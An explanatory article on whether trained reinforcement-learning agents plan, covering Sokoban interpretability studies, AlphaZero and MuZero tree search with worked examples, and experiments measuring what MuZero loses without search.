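# Learned planning inside trained agents compared with explicit search at decision time

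## Trained policies, search and what counts as planning

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing what to do now by working out what would follow from it later. Game-playing programs have traditionally done this by search. The program lists its possible moves, the positions they lead to, the moves possible from there and so on, and picks the move with the best prospects. AlphaZero and MuZero, two systems from Google DeepMind, search before every move. In other programs, a neural network receives the position and outputs a move without any search procedure, so any foresight in the move must come from the network's training. Some of these networks solve puzzles and play chess well enough to raise the question of whether they have learned to plan, and what that would mean. A related practical question is whether an agent needs a search procedure to find another route when its usual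 one closes, or whether a trained network can find one alone.

### Agents, rewards and models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from reward. At each step the agent is in some state (in a board game, the position of all the pieces). It takes an action, lands in a new state and receives a numerical reward. The agent's *policy* is a function, here usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its actions; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action is the total reward it can expect after taking that action. Many systems discount future rewards, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ no greater than 1. Planning matters most where an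 action with a good immediate reward has a bad value.

A *world model* is a component that predicts what follows from an action. Programmers can supply it, as they did by giving AlphaZero the rules of its games, or the system can learn it from experience, as MuZero does. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a world model, while model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy or value function from reward without giving the agent a separate model to plan with.

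Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used a typical model-free method. Their network outputs a policy π and an estimate v of the current situation's value. After the agent acts, the method compares v with g, the reward that followed, and changes the network's weights in proportion to (g − v) ∇ log π(a | s). The action becomes more probable in similar situations if more reward followed than expected, and less probable if less did. The update contains no prediction of the next state. "Model-free" means that the programmers didn't build in a model, but training may still produce something like one inside the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found parts of such a model in the weights of a model-free agent.

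An agent with a world model can use it to plan in the background, during training, or at decision time. In background planning, the agent picks a state it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow from some action there, and adjusts its stored values or its policy as if the event had happened. Acting is then fast because the results are already in memory. In decision-time planning, the agent starts from the present state, considers possible future actions and their consequences, chooses one action and usually discards the rest of the computation. This focuses computation on the current situation but takes time at every move. The dispute about trained networks is about decision-time planning.

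Doing the computation in advance, during training, is called amortization, a term borrowed from accounting. An amortized policy is a network trained to directly output the answers that search or long experience would give. What the agent loses by not searching depends a good deal on what the network stored during training.

### A grid with two doors

An agent must get from S to G in a small grid. Dots are floor, # is wall and D is an open door.

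```
     1  2  3  4  5
a    .  .  S  .  .
b    #  D  #  #  D
c    .  .  G  .  .
```

Each move has a reward of −1. The goal is four moves from S through the left door (left, down, down, right) and six through the right door, so the value of S is −4. Suppose the left door turns into wall after training. The value of S drops to −6, and the best first move becomes right instead of left.

A memorized table of moves has one entry for each square, learned from long experience. The entry for S is "left" and the entry for a2 is "down", so with the left door gone, the agent steps left and then keeps pushing down against the wall. From a4, the routes to G through the two doors are both five moves long. If the entry for a4 is "right", only two of the ten remaining entries are wrong, those for S and a2. More training would correct them, as would background planning with a corrected model, but nothing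 corrects them while the agent stands at the wall. Indexing the table by the whole layout instead of by the square does not help much. If each of the thirteen squares other than S and G can be floor or wall, there are 2^13 = 8,192 layouts, and a layout that never came up in training has no entry.

A tree search stores no moves. It needs a world model, in this case a function that takes the layout, a square and a move and returns the next square. With the left door closed, the search reaches a2 and a4 after one move and a1 and a5 after two. The branch through a1 is a dead end, but the one through a5 continues through b5, c5 and c4 and reaches G on the sixth move. The agent then takes the first step of that route. The search needs no training, but it depends on its model. If it used an old map that still showed the left door open, it would send the agent to the same wall as the table does.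 It also needs enough time. A search that stopped at four moves would not reach G, and the amount of computation grows quickly in larger problems, because a tree d moves deep with b moves available at each point can have b^d branches.

The third method is a network that spreads information outward from the goal. Imagine one cell for each square, connected only to its neighbors, with every cell applying the same rule over and over. The goal cell holds 0. In each round, every other floor cell takes a number one higher than the lowest number next to it, and wall cells hold nothing. With the left door closed, c4 has a 1 after the first round, c5 a 2 after the second, and the numbers then climb through the right door until S receives a 6 in the sixth round. The agent steps to whichever neighbor has the lowest number, which is a4. (The numbers are the values with the minus sign removed.)

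This network can find a route when the door is closed without any change to its weights, because they encode a rule for working out routes rather than a particular route. But it has to run for enough rounds. With both doors open, S gets its number in the fourth round, so a network that always stopped after four rounds would solve the original grid but fail on the altered one. Two more rounds would be enough to solve the altered grid.

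Training does not necessarily produce a rule of this kind. In a network that only ever saw the original grid, the fixed sequence "left, down, down, right" would earn as much reward as the spreading rule, so training would not favor the rule. Training on thousands of different layouts does favor it, because a network then has far too much to memorize. For this reason, Guez and colleagues chose environments that generate a new layout for each episode.

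### Sokoban

Much of the evidence about plans inside trained agents comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that researchers commonly use. The agent moves on an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets, and must push every box onto a target. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. If it moves into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and another 10 for completing the level, with penalties of 0.01 for each step and 1 for pushing a box off a target. It has about 120 steps to complete the level.

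The agent cannot pull boxes, so some pushes cannot be undone. On the board below, @ is the agent, $ is a box, and a dot is a target.

```
#######
#  ####
#  ####
#@$.$.#
#  ####
#######
```

The agent can push the nearer box in three directions. Pushing it right puts it on a target immediately and earns a reward of 1, but the box then blocks the corridor. The agent can't get past it or push it further, because the other box is directly behind it, so the other box will never reach its target. Pushing the nearer box down wedges it into a corner with walls below and to the right, and no later push can get it out. Only the upward push works. The agent walks round underneath the box, pushes it up one square, enters the corridor and pushes the other box onto its target. It then comes back out, walks round above the first box, pushes it back down and finally pushes it right.

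The solution takes 15 moves and earns 12 − 0.15 = 11.85. The tempting push to the right earns 1 immediately, but the agent can then only lose 0.01 per step until time runs out, for a total of about −0.2. An agent that goes by immediate reward will make that push every time. Bush and colleagues built 200 test levels on this pattern, with corridors of various lengths, to detect agents that act without foresight.

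Corners are easy to learn to avoid because the neighboring squares are enough to identify them. Blocked corridors are harder because whether a push makes the level unsolvable depends on what lies at the other end. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method solves all large levels quickly. Culberson's result applies to levels of unlimited size, so it does not make any particular 8×8 level difficult, but it does suggest that no short list of tricks will cover the game.

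### Three tests for planning

Definitions of planning are fairly similar across fields. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. Neuroscientists define it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. In reinforcement learning, it usually means using a world model to predict which actions will turn out well. This last definition excludes model-free networks without any examination of what they have learned, so researchers who wanted to leave open whether such networks plan had to use other tests, and they have not all used the same one.

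Guez and colleagues judge whether an agent plans by its behavior. They question whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans merely because it contains no explicit look-ahead, if it has learned to imitate a planning procedure almost perfectly. They look for three properties. A planning agent should generalize to new situations, because it can work out an answer on the spot, whereas a memorized mapping would have to cover a vast number of cases. It should learn from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often simpler to learn than the value of every position. It should also do better with more time to think. To test this last property, they fix the agent's action to one that has no effect while the network keeps computing, for up to ten steps at the start of an episode. Later work calls these *thinking steps*.

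Anyone can run this test on any agent, but each property can have a cause other than planning. An architecture that happens to suit grids may learn from little data without planning, and a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next, might need a few steps to settle. Bush and colleagues similarly object that complex learned heuristics could produce behavior that looks like planning in the environments studied. Their own criterion concerns what happens inside the network. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. It can make these predictions in any way, so it need not have a separate world model.

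Researchers look for planning inside a network with probes and interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes some of the network's activations, g, and computes a weighted sum w·g as a score for each possible answer. It might predict whether a box will leave a certain square upward, downward, to the left, to the right or never. Researchers train the probe on recorded episodes, in which they know what happened later. If it predicts well on new episodes, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can extract. Even then, the probe could be working out the answer itself from the layout, so Bush and colleagues limited their smallest probes to 160 parameters and compared them with probes trained on the raw board. The network may also carry information that it never uses, as Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Planning in a recurrent neural network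 that plays Sokoban*. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information might be there in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or the researchers might have probed for the wrong thing.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information that a probe decodes. The researcher edits the activations along the direction the probe learned, for example to change its prediction for a square from "left" to "never", and then lets the agent continue. If the agent's moves change to match, and random edits of the same size do not have this effect, the activations help to cause the behavior. Failed edits are hard to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues report that weak edits may do nothing, strong ones can make the agent act at random, and an edit to one square leaves contradictory information in the others. Even a successful edit does not show how the network arrived at its plan.

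That gap is why Taufeeque and colleagues separate plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, so someone following memorized directions to the station has a plan but is not searching. A network *causally represents* its plan if a simple model m can read the plan from the activations and if editing the activations changes the agent's behavior accordingly. Formally, given the current activations z_t and a possible later state s_k, m(z_t, s_k) should approximate a_k, the action the agent takes in that state, even after z_t is modified. Search also requires the network to generate several whole or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

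Different criteria for planning can give different verdicts on the spreading network from the two-door grid. It does well on behavior, since it handles new layouts and improves with extra rounds. It also has a causally represented plan, because its numbers determine the move from every square and changing them would divert the agent. It seems to meet Bush and colleagues' criteria too, if its numbers count as predicted consequences. It is much less clear whether the network searches. It never holds two complete routes at once, but each cell picks the lowest of its neighbors' numbers, which could be called a choice between partial routes.

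The inner criteria and a behavioral test can also disagree in the other direction. A hand-written tree search plans by the inner criteria, because it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on the best. But if its map is outdated or it searches only four moves ahead, it still fails when the left door closes, so it would fail the behavioral test on altered grids.

Researchers have disagreed about whether trained Sokoban agents search. Bush and colleagues concluded that an agent of the kind Guez and colleagues had introduced plans by something resembling search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in the same kind of network but concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they could find no value attached to each candidate plan. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues described competing path segments inside the network that suppress one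 another until the most strongly active one is left. Whether this amounts to search depends on whether the strength of an activation counts as an estimate of how good a path is. They argue that it resembles one, but note that the activations ignore a path's length, which a true value would reflect in a game that penalizes every step.

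## How AlphaZero and MuZero search before each move

The tree search on the two-door grid could try every sequence of moves, but chess has too many. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.5 million sequences of four moves and 1.8 billion of six. AlphaZero follows only a small selection of them. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how good positions are, and a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses those outputs to choose which sequences to extend. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's search is almost unchanged from that of AlphaGo Zero, a program for Go alone, presented less than two months earlier in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues).

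### From position to move

The network takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v). The vector p contains a probability p_a for each move a. The number v estimates the final result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to 1 for a win. For chess the network has 4,672 move outputs, most of which are illegal in any position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

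The search tree begins as a single node, the current position. Each edge out of a node is a legal move, and the program stores four numbers for it:

- N(s, a), the number of times the search has taken move a from position s;
- W(s, a), the sum of the values that came back from those visits;
- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), their average, which starts at 0;
- P(s, a), the prior, which is the network's probability p_a for the move.

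The tree grows by one position per *simulation*, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games. A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each node it selects the move with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The first visit to a move halves its bonus, because the denominator goes from 1 to 2. Visits to other moves slowly raise it again through the square root, so the search eventually returns to neglected moves. After many visits the bonuses shrink, and the choice depends mainly on Q.

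When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The new position's moves get their priors from p, with N, W and Q all at zero. If the game is over there, the program uses the result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The program then backs up the value by going back along the path to the root, adding 1 to N and the value to W for each move. The value's sign alternates from one move to the next, because a position worth 0.4 to White is worth −0.4 to Black.

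The search is still called "Monte Carlo" because earlier programs of this type judged a position by playing quick, partly random games from it to the end. The versions of AlphaGo that beat the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol still did this alongside their networks, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use only v to judge positions.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

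π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly π favors the most visited move. At τ = 1 the probabilities are proportional to the visit counts, and as τ approaches 0 the most visited move gets all the probability. AlphaZero samples moves in proportion to their visits in training, for variety, and plays the most visited move in matches. It doesn't choose the move with the highest Q because that value could come from a single visit. The next search reuses the part of the tree below the chosen move.

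### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose White is in check and has three legal moves. Move A captures the checking piece with the queen, B moves the king, and C blocks the check with a rook. Capturing a checking piece is usually good, so the network gives A a prior probability of 0.60, B 0.25 and C 0.15. Here the capture is a mistake, because Black can then win the queen by pinning it to the king with a rook.

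The table shows eight simulations with c_puct = 1, and all values are from White's perspective. The values in the sixth column are invented, and everything else follows from the formula.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected | Value returned | New Q of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A | −0.8 | −0.30 |
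| 3 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.21 | B | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.26 | B | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.30 | C | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.07 | B | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.08 | B | +0.2 | +0.20 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.10 | B | +0.2 | +0.20 |

All visit counts start at zero, so the square root is zero and the three moves tie. The example breaks the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior, which is A, the capture. The network evaluates the position after the capture at +0.2, which does not account for the pin. In the second simulation, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 · √1 / 2 = 0.5 and is chosen again, but its position is already in the tree, so the simulation continues to one of Black's replies. The reply the network rates most probable is the pin. With the pin on the board, the loss of the queen is easy to detect, and the network returns −0.8. The average for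 A falls to (0.2 − 0.8) / 2 = −0.3.

From then on most of the visits go to B. Move C gets one visit in the fifth simulation, when its bonus, not yet reduced by any visits, is 0.15 · √4 = 0.30 and just exceeds B's score. C turns out slightly bad. After eight simulations, A has 2 visits, B has 5 and C has 1. AlphaZero would play B in a match, while the network alone would have played A. If the search continued and B kept returning 0.2, the eleventh simulation would still go back to A.

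The search found the mistake by applying the same network to a later position, where the danger was easier to detect. But it still relied on the network's prior to lead it to the pin. If Black had had only two replies, with the network giving the pin a prior of 0.01 and the other reply always returning +0.2, the search would have tried the harmless reply 16 times before trying the pin. After eight simulations, A would have had six visits and AlphaZero would have chosen it. A strong prior saves a lot of search, but when it is wrong, a short search can miss the refutation.

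Averaging is unusual in chess. Most chess engines of the time used alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best move and skips branches that can't affect the result. Alpha-beta search would value A at −0.8 as soon as it reached the pin. AlphaZero's average is −0.3 after two visits and would be −0.70 after ten if all the later visits returned −0.8. The average approaches the alpha-beta value only as the visits concentrate on Black's best reply. Silver, Hubert and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network, whose estimates contain occasional large errors. These errors tend to cancel out in a large subtree, whereas a search that always takes the best value passes the biggest error up to the root.

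AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the alpha-beta engine that had won the main computer-chess championship of 2016, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Both programs had a minute per move. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 80,000, so AlphaZero made up for its much smaller search by choosing more effectively which positions to examine.

### Training the network on its own searches

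AlphaZero's network begins with random weights and learns only from games that the program plays against itself. In every position of such a game, the program runs a search and samples a move from π. Once the game ends, it has a result z for each position, which is 1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. It stores the position together with π and z, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

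loss = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. The last keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, and λ sets its strength.

In the example, p was (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), and the visit counts 2, 5 and 1 give π = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125). The network computes p by exponentiating one raw score per move and dividing each result by the total. The second term changes these raw scores in proportion to π − p, which is −0.35 for the capture, +0.375 for the king move and −0.025 for the block. The capture therefore becomes less probable and the king move more probable, both in this position and in others that the network represents similarly. If the network learns to match π well, the next search in such a position starts with the king move and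 can use its simulations to examine what follows. That search produces a better π, which becomes the next training target.

Each round of search thus trains the network to reproduce part of the search's result, which makes the network an amortized policy. The network reproduces only part of it because it evaluates each position in a single pass, with weights shared across all positions, while the search that produced the training target ran the network hundreds of times on one position. The target also changes during training, since a better network improves the search.

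The loop can get stuck if the network stops suggesting a good move, because a move that the search rarely visits also gets a low training target. AlphaZero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the root during training. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise has a weight of one quarter, which is enough for the search to try any move occasionally. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialized processors, called TPUs, to generate games and 64 more to train the network.

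Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. They posted the paper in May 2017, five months before DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero. The "expert" is a tree search that finds strong moves in individual positions but does not generalize to others. The "apprentice" is a network that imitates the expert, generalizes its choices and guides its next searches. They used expert iteration to improve on the best existing programs for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

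AlphaZero and MuZero are versions of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. The usual improvement step looks one action ahead and takes the action with the highest value. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, tree search looks several steps ahead instead. This gives the network more to learn from in each round.

### A model without the rules

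AlphaZero uses the rules of the game in three places inside its search: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognize the end of the game. Many problems come without such rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with a learned world model. Their system, MuZero, has three connected networks:

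- a representation function, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), which turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or video-game frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state;
- a dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), which takes a hidden state and an imagined action and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), which outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

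The superscript k counts imagined steps from the present. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies h once and then g three times, without interacting with the real game. The search is otherwise similar to AlphaZero's, but its nodes hold hidden states instead of board positions. Its selection formula replaces c_puct with a factor that starts at 1.25 and rises slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800. Because video-game scores can be any size, the search also rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree.

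MuZero learns the model from games it has played. The training program takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes the observations up to some moment with h, and then applies g once for each of the next five actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted move probabilities with the visit counts of the search at that step, and the predicted value with a measure of how the game went. In board games this measure is the final result. In Atari games, which can last for half an hour, it is the sum of the next ten discounted rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position reached after them. The program then adjusts all three networks together to reduce the errors.

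MuZero's training doesn't compare hidden states with later observations, so the model never has to reproduce a board or a screen. Earlier learned models were often built to predict every pixel, and they used much of their capacity on details that didn't affect the choice of action. On the two-door grid, MuZero's hidden state could leave out the color of the walls, but it would have to record whether the left door was open, because the value of the starting square depends on it. The drawback is that a hidden state has no fixed meaning and need not contain enough information to reconstruct the position it represents.

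MuZero's search can also break the rules of the game. It has the list of legal moves only at the root, and it can continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that this works in practice because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to actions that never occur in its training games. Below the root, MuZero therefore relies on what the network learned from those games to avoid illegal moves, while AlphaZero can check any move against the rules.

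With the same number of simulations, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. On the standard set of 57 Atari games, it outscored R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, in 42. But it failed completely in some games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must pass a long series of obstacles before the first reward. MuZero scored 0 there, while human testers averaged about 4,750 and R2D2 about 2,060. A learned model can hardly predict a reward that is missing from the games it was trained on, so a search that uses the model has no predicted reward to guide it.

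### The networks with and without search

The network inside each of these systems can also play without search, by choosing the move to which it gives the highest probability. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network this way in a tournament against the full system and earlier versions of AlphaGo. The searching programs had five seconds per move. The results are Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

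| Program | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion using tree search on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, the network alone, without search, was rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan. By the Elo formula, it would win more than a third of their games.

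Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the same network's rating. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system, though no tournament could measure such odds directly. The full system also used far more computation. In training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so five seconds of search would allow roughly 20,000 runs of the network, while the network playing alone runs once per move.

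AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training, after it had picked up many subtler ideas, and this may show what kind of knowledge is hard to absorb. A ladder is a forced chase in Go that can run diagonally across the whole board, and whether the chased stones escape may depend on a single stone at the far end. Human beginners learn ladders early because they can follow the chase move by move. Ladders resemble the blocked corridors in Sokoban, where the right push also depends on something far away.

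Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) gave the trained MuZero between a tenth of a second and 50 seconds per move in Go, and its rating rose by more than 1,000 points as the time increased. A tenth of a second corresponds to the 800 simulations per move used in training, so the gain came from searches up to 500 times longer than any it had trained with. The curve of rating against search time almost matched that of AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Errors in the learned model were therefore not holding MuZero back much, even though training had checked its predictions only five steps ahead.

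Extra search helped much less in Atari games. MuZero's average score across all 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move, then leveled off, and declined a little with much longer searches. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the policy had internalized the benefits of search.

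The MuZero researchers looked more closely at Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They trained a network with 50 simulations per move, then tested it with various numbers of simulations, including none. The network scored higher with search than without it at every stage of training, but the improvement was much smaller than in the same test in Go. The comparison is rough because Go results were measured in Elo ratings and Ms. Pac-Man results in game scores, but the contrast was large enough for the researchers to conclude that search helps most in games that demand precise planning.

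Schrittwieser and colleagues also suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari games, which would make long imagined sequences unreliable. If looking far ahead rarely helps in Ms. Pac-Man, an agent would lose little in unfamiliar situations by acting directly from its trained policy. If the model is inaccurate, a better one might make search valuable in those situations too. Searching with the game's real simulator instead of the learned model could show which explanation is right, as the comparison with AlphaZero did in Go, but the researchers report no such test for Atari.

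Another experiment on Ms. Pac-Man varied the number of simulations per move during training but used 50 for every agent in the final test. Agents trained with more simulations learned faster and finished with higher scores, though six per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. Search can therefore matter both as a source of training targets and as a way of choosing moves. Later experiments removed it from each role separately.

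Strong game engines still search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, and KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, both combine a network trained on self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but in 2020 it began evaluating positions with a small neural network, which has since fully replaced its handwritten evaluation. Leela's networks can now play good chess from a single forward pass, which makes them useful for studying what a network can do without search.

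## What MuZero loses when it stops searching

MuZero's search supplies the policy's training targets. It also chooses the agent's actions, both after training and during it, when they determine which situations the network learns from. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switched these uses off separately to measure how much each contributed.

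The experiments used eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. In Hero, the player clears a mine and rescues trapped miners. The third was Minipacman, a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze in every episode. The others were Sokoban, Go on a small 9×9 board, and three simulated control problems: swinging a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid figure stand.

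### Removing one use at a time

The table gives the scores of three reduced versions of MuZero, all of which act directly from the policy in the final test. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero, which searches in the final test, gets 100. A version without search-based targets still computes its targets by looking one action ahead.

| Task | Simulations per move | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only | Search for both |
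|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 50 | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid | 50 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Hero | 50 | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 50 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 10 | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban | 25 | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| 9×9 Go | 150 | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Median | | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

A version that never looked more than one action ahead, in training or in testing, had a median score of 46.7. Search during training therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and an agent trained with search can usually stop searching afterwards with little loss in score.

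In two environments, the loss was much larger than the median. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, with search and 40% without it. In Acrobot, it lost two thirds of its score without search. The Sokoban figure of 88.1 also understates the loss. The agent solved 97% of levels with search and 85% without it, so it failed about five times as many levels when it didn't search.

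The two training uses of search are not interchangeable either. The agent learned nothing in Sokoban when search only picked its training actions, or in Acrobot when search only supplied the targets. A poor world model seems to have caused the Acrobot failure. The targets-only version began to earn reward there when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict the agent's observations, which MuZero normally does not do. This change made little difference to the final scores in the other tasks where they tried it.

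### How much search training needs

Hamrick and colleagues next limited how far ahead the training search could look, while keeping the number of simulations the same, and tested the resulting policies without search. Policies trained with a two-step limit still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search during training improved the policies in those two games, as well as in Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but made them worse in Minipacman.

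A simplified version of the search used the selection formula only for the first action of each simulation and sampled all later actions from the policy. This change had no measurable effect outside Go. In most of these tasks, then, the training search only needs to try the available actions, simulate continuing from each with the current policy, and compare the results. It does not need to find long, clever sequences of actions or build a tree.

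Running more simulations per move during training improved the policy in every task up to a point, but very large numbers of simulations harmed it in many tasks.

### More simulations, a perfect model and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether longer searches would help their trained agents by allowing up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. Scores improved slightly in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and showed no clear change in the other four tasks. The median score was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations than with the number used in training.

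They then replaced the learned model with the real simulator of each task, a test that Schrittwieser and colleagues did not run in their Atari experiments. In Ms. Pac-Man, 625 simulations with the real simulator more than doubled the score, so planning does help in this game when the model is good enough. Part of the gain may come from information that no player has, because the simulator also tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible. In Hero, extra search made no difference even with the simulator, and the median gain across tasks was only about 2 points.

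In Minipacman, the researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, either from the same generator or with a different, hand-designed layout. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores with the simulator still leveled off well below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

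An exact model was therefore not enough to make up for the missing training. On the two-door grid, a tree search can continue until it reaches the goal, so it doesn't need to estimate how good a square is. A Minipacman game lasts much longer than any simulation, so the search relies on the network's value estimates where its simulations stop. If those estimates are wrong in an unfamiliar maze, the search will misjudge positions even with a perfect simulator.

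Hamrick and colleagues showed how serious such errors can be by replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action before going deeper and doesn't use the policy. Their version picked the action with the highest value found. Any amount of this search sharply lowered scores, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, yet picking the highest-valued result did much worse than following the policy without search.

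This is probably because the value network learns from positions the agent reaches. Its estimates are worse for positions that follow rarely taken actions, and a search that picks the highest value will favor whichever action the network overestimates most. If the best action is worth 0.5 and the other four are worth 0.3, overestimating one of those four by more than 0.2 is enough to make the search pick the wrong action. MCTS avoids much of this problem because the policy steers it away from unusual actions.

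### Where the learned model is accurate

The learned model has the same weakness as the value network. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured it in three environments: Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they added up the discounted rewards that really followed,

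v = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1),

and compared the total with v̂, the same sum computed from the rewards the model predicted. The error |v − v̂| involves no value network, so it measures the model alone.

For action sequences that MuZero would choose, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily with length, even within the five or ten steps covered in training. Each imagined step starts from the hidden state that the previous one produced, so mistakes carry forward. For example, if each step had a 98% chance of preserving what matters about the state, the chance of preserving it throughout would be about 90% over five steps and 36% over fifty.

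He et al. also ranked all sequences of four or eight actions by how likely MuZero was to take them, and found that the error grew as the sequences became less likely. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, so a search using such a model could miss an excellent plan even after evaluating it.

Training can still succeed with such a model because the agent keeps testing its plans in the real game. The search produces actions slightly different from the current policy's, the agent tries them, and the resulting rewards become training data. If the model was wrong about those actions, the next update corrects it. The model only has to be accurate for play slightly different from the agent's current play, and this range shifts as the agent improves. After training, the weights are fixed, so a deeper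 search can go well outside that range and the model's errors there are no longer corrected.

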